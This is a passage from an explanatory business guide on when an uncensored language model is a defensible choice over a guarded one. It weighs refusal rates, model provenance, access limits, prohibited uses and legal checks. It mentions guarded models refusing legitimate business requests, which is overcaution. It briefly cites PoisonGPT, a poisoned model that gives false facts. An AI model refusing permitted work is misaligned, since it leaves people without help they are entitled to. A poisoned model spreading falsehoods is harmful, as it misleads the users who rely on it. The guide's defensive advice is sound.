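None of these controls would have stopped PoisonGPT from giving the wrong name for the first man on the moon. An isolated model with no permissions can still write a false summary that leads the broker to reject a valid claim. To catch such errors, the firm needs an employee to compare at least some of the summaries with the letters, and to keep doing so even if the first month goes well.

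### When an uncensored model is a defensible choice

A few businesses have a good reason to use an uncensored model. A security team may need to study real attack code, a publisher of violent thrillers may want text without moral warnings, and a company that trains staff to recognise abuse may need realistic examples. Each business should first measure how often a guarded model refuses its actual requests, and then try a second guarded model. A second guarded model would have been enough for the Swiss court papers.

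If neither will do the work, an uncensored model is defensible when the company knows who made it and what it was built from, and when only trained employees can use it. Dolphin's makers, for instance, name the base models they start from and have published under a recognisable identity for years. An account that opened this week offers neither advantage. A company with specialist help can instead have its own contractor adapt the official release, so it doesn't have to trust a stranger's copy.

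The company should also decide in advance which uses to prohibit, because the model won't block them, and name a person responsible for the model. That person should check the law on the material involved, because some content, such as sexual material about children, is illegal in many countries regardless of who produces it or why.

An uncensored model is very hard to justify in a public product. Even Hartford thinks popular chatbots should resist dangerous questions. A firm that needs more permissive answers for its customers can usually start with a guarded model that refuses fewer requests, and keep a filter for those it never wants to fulfil.
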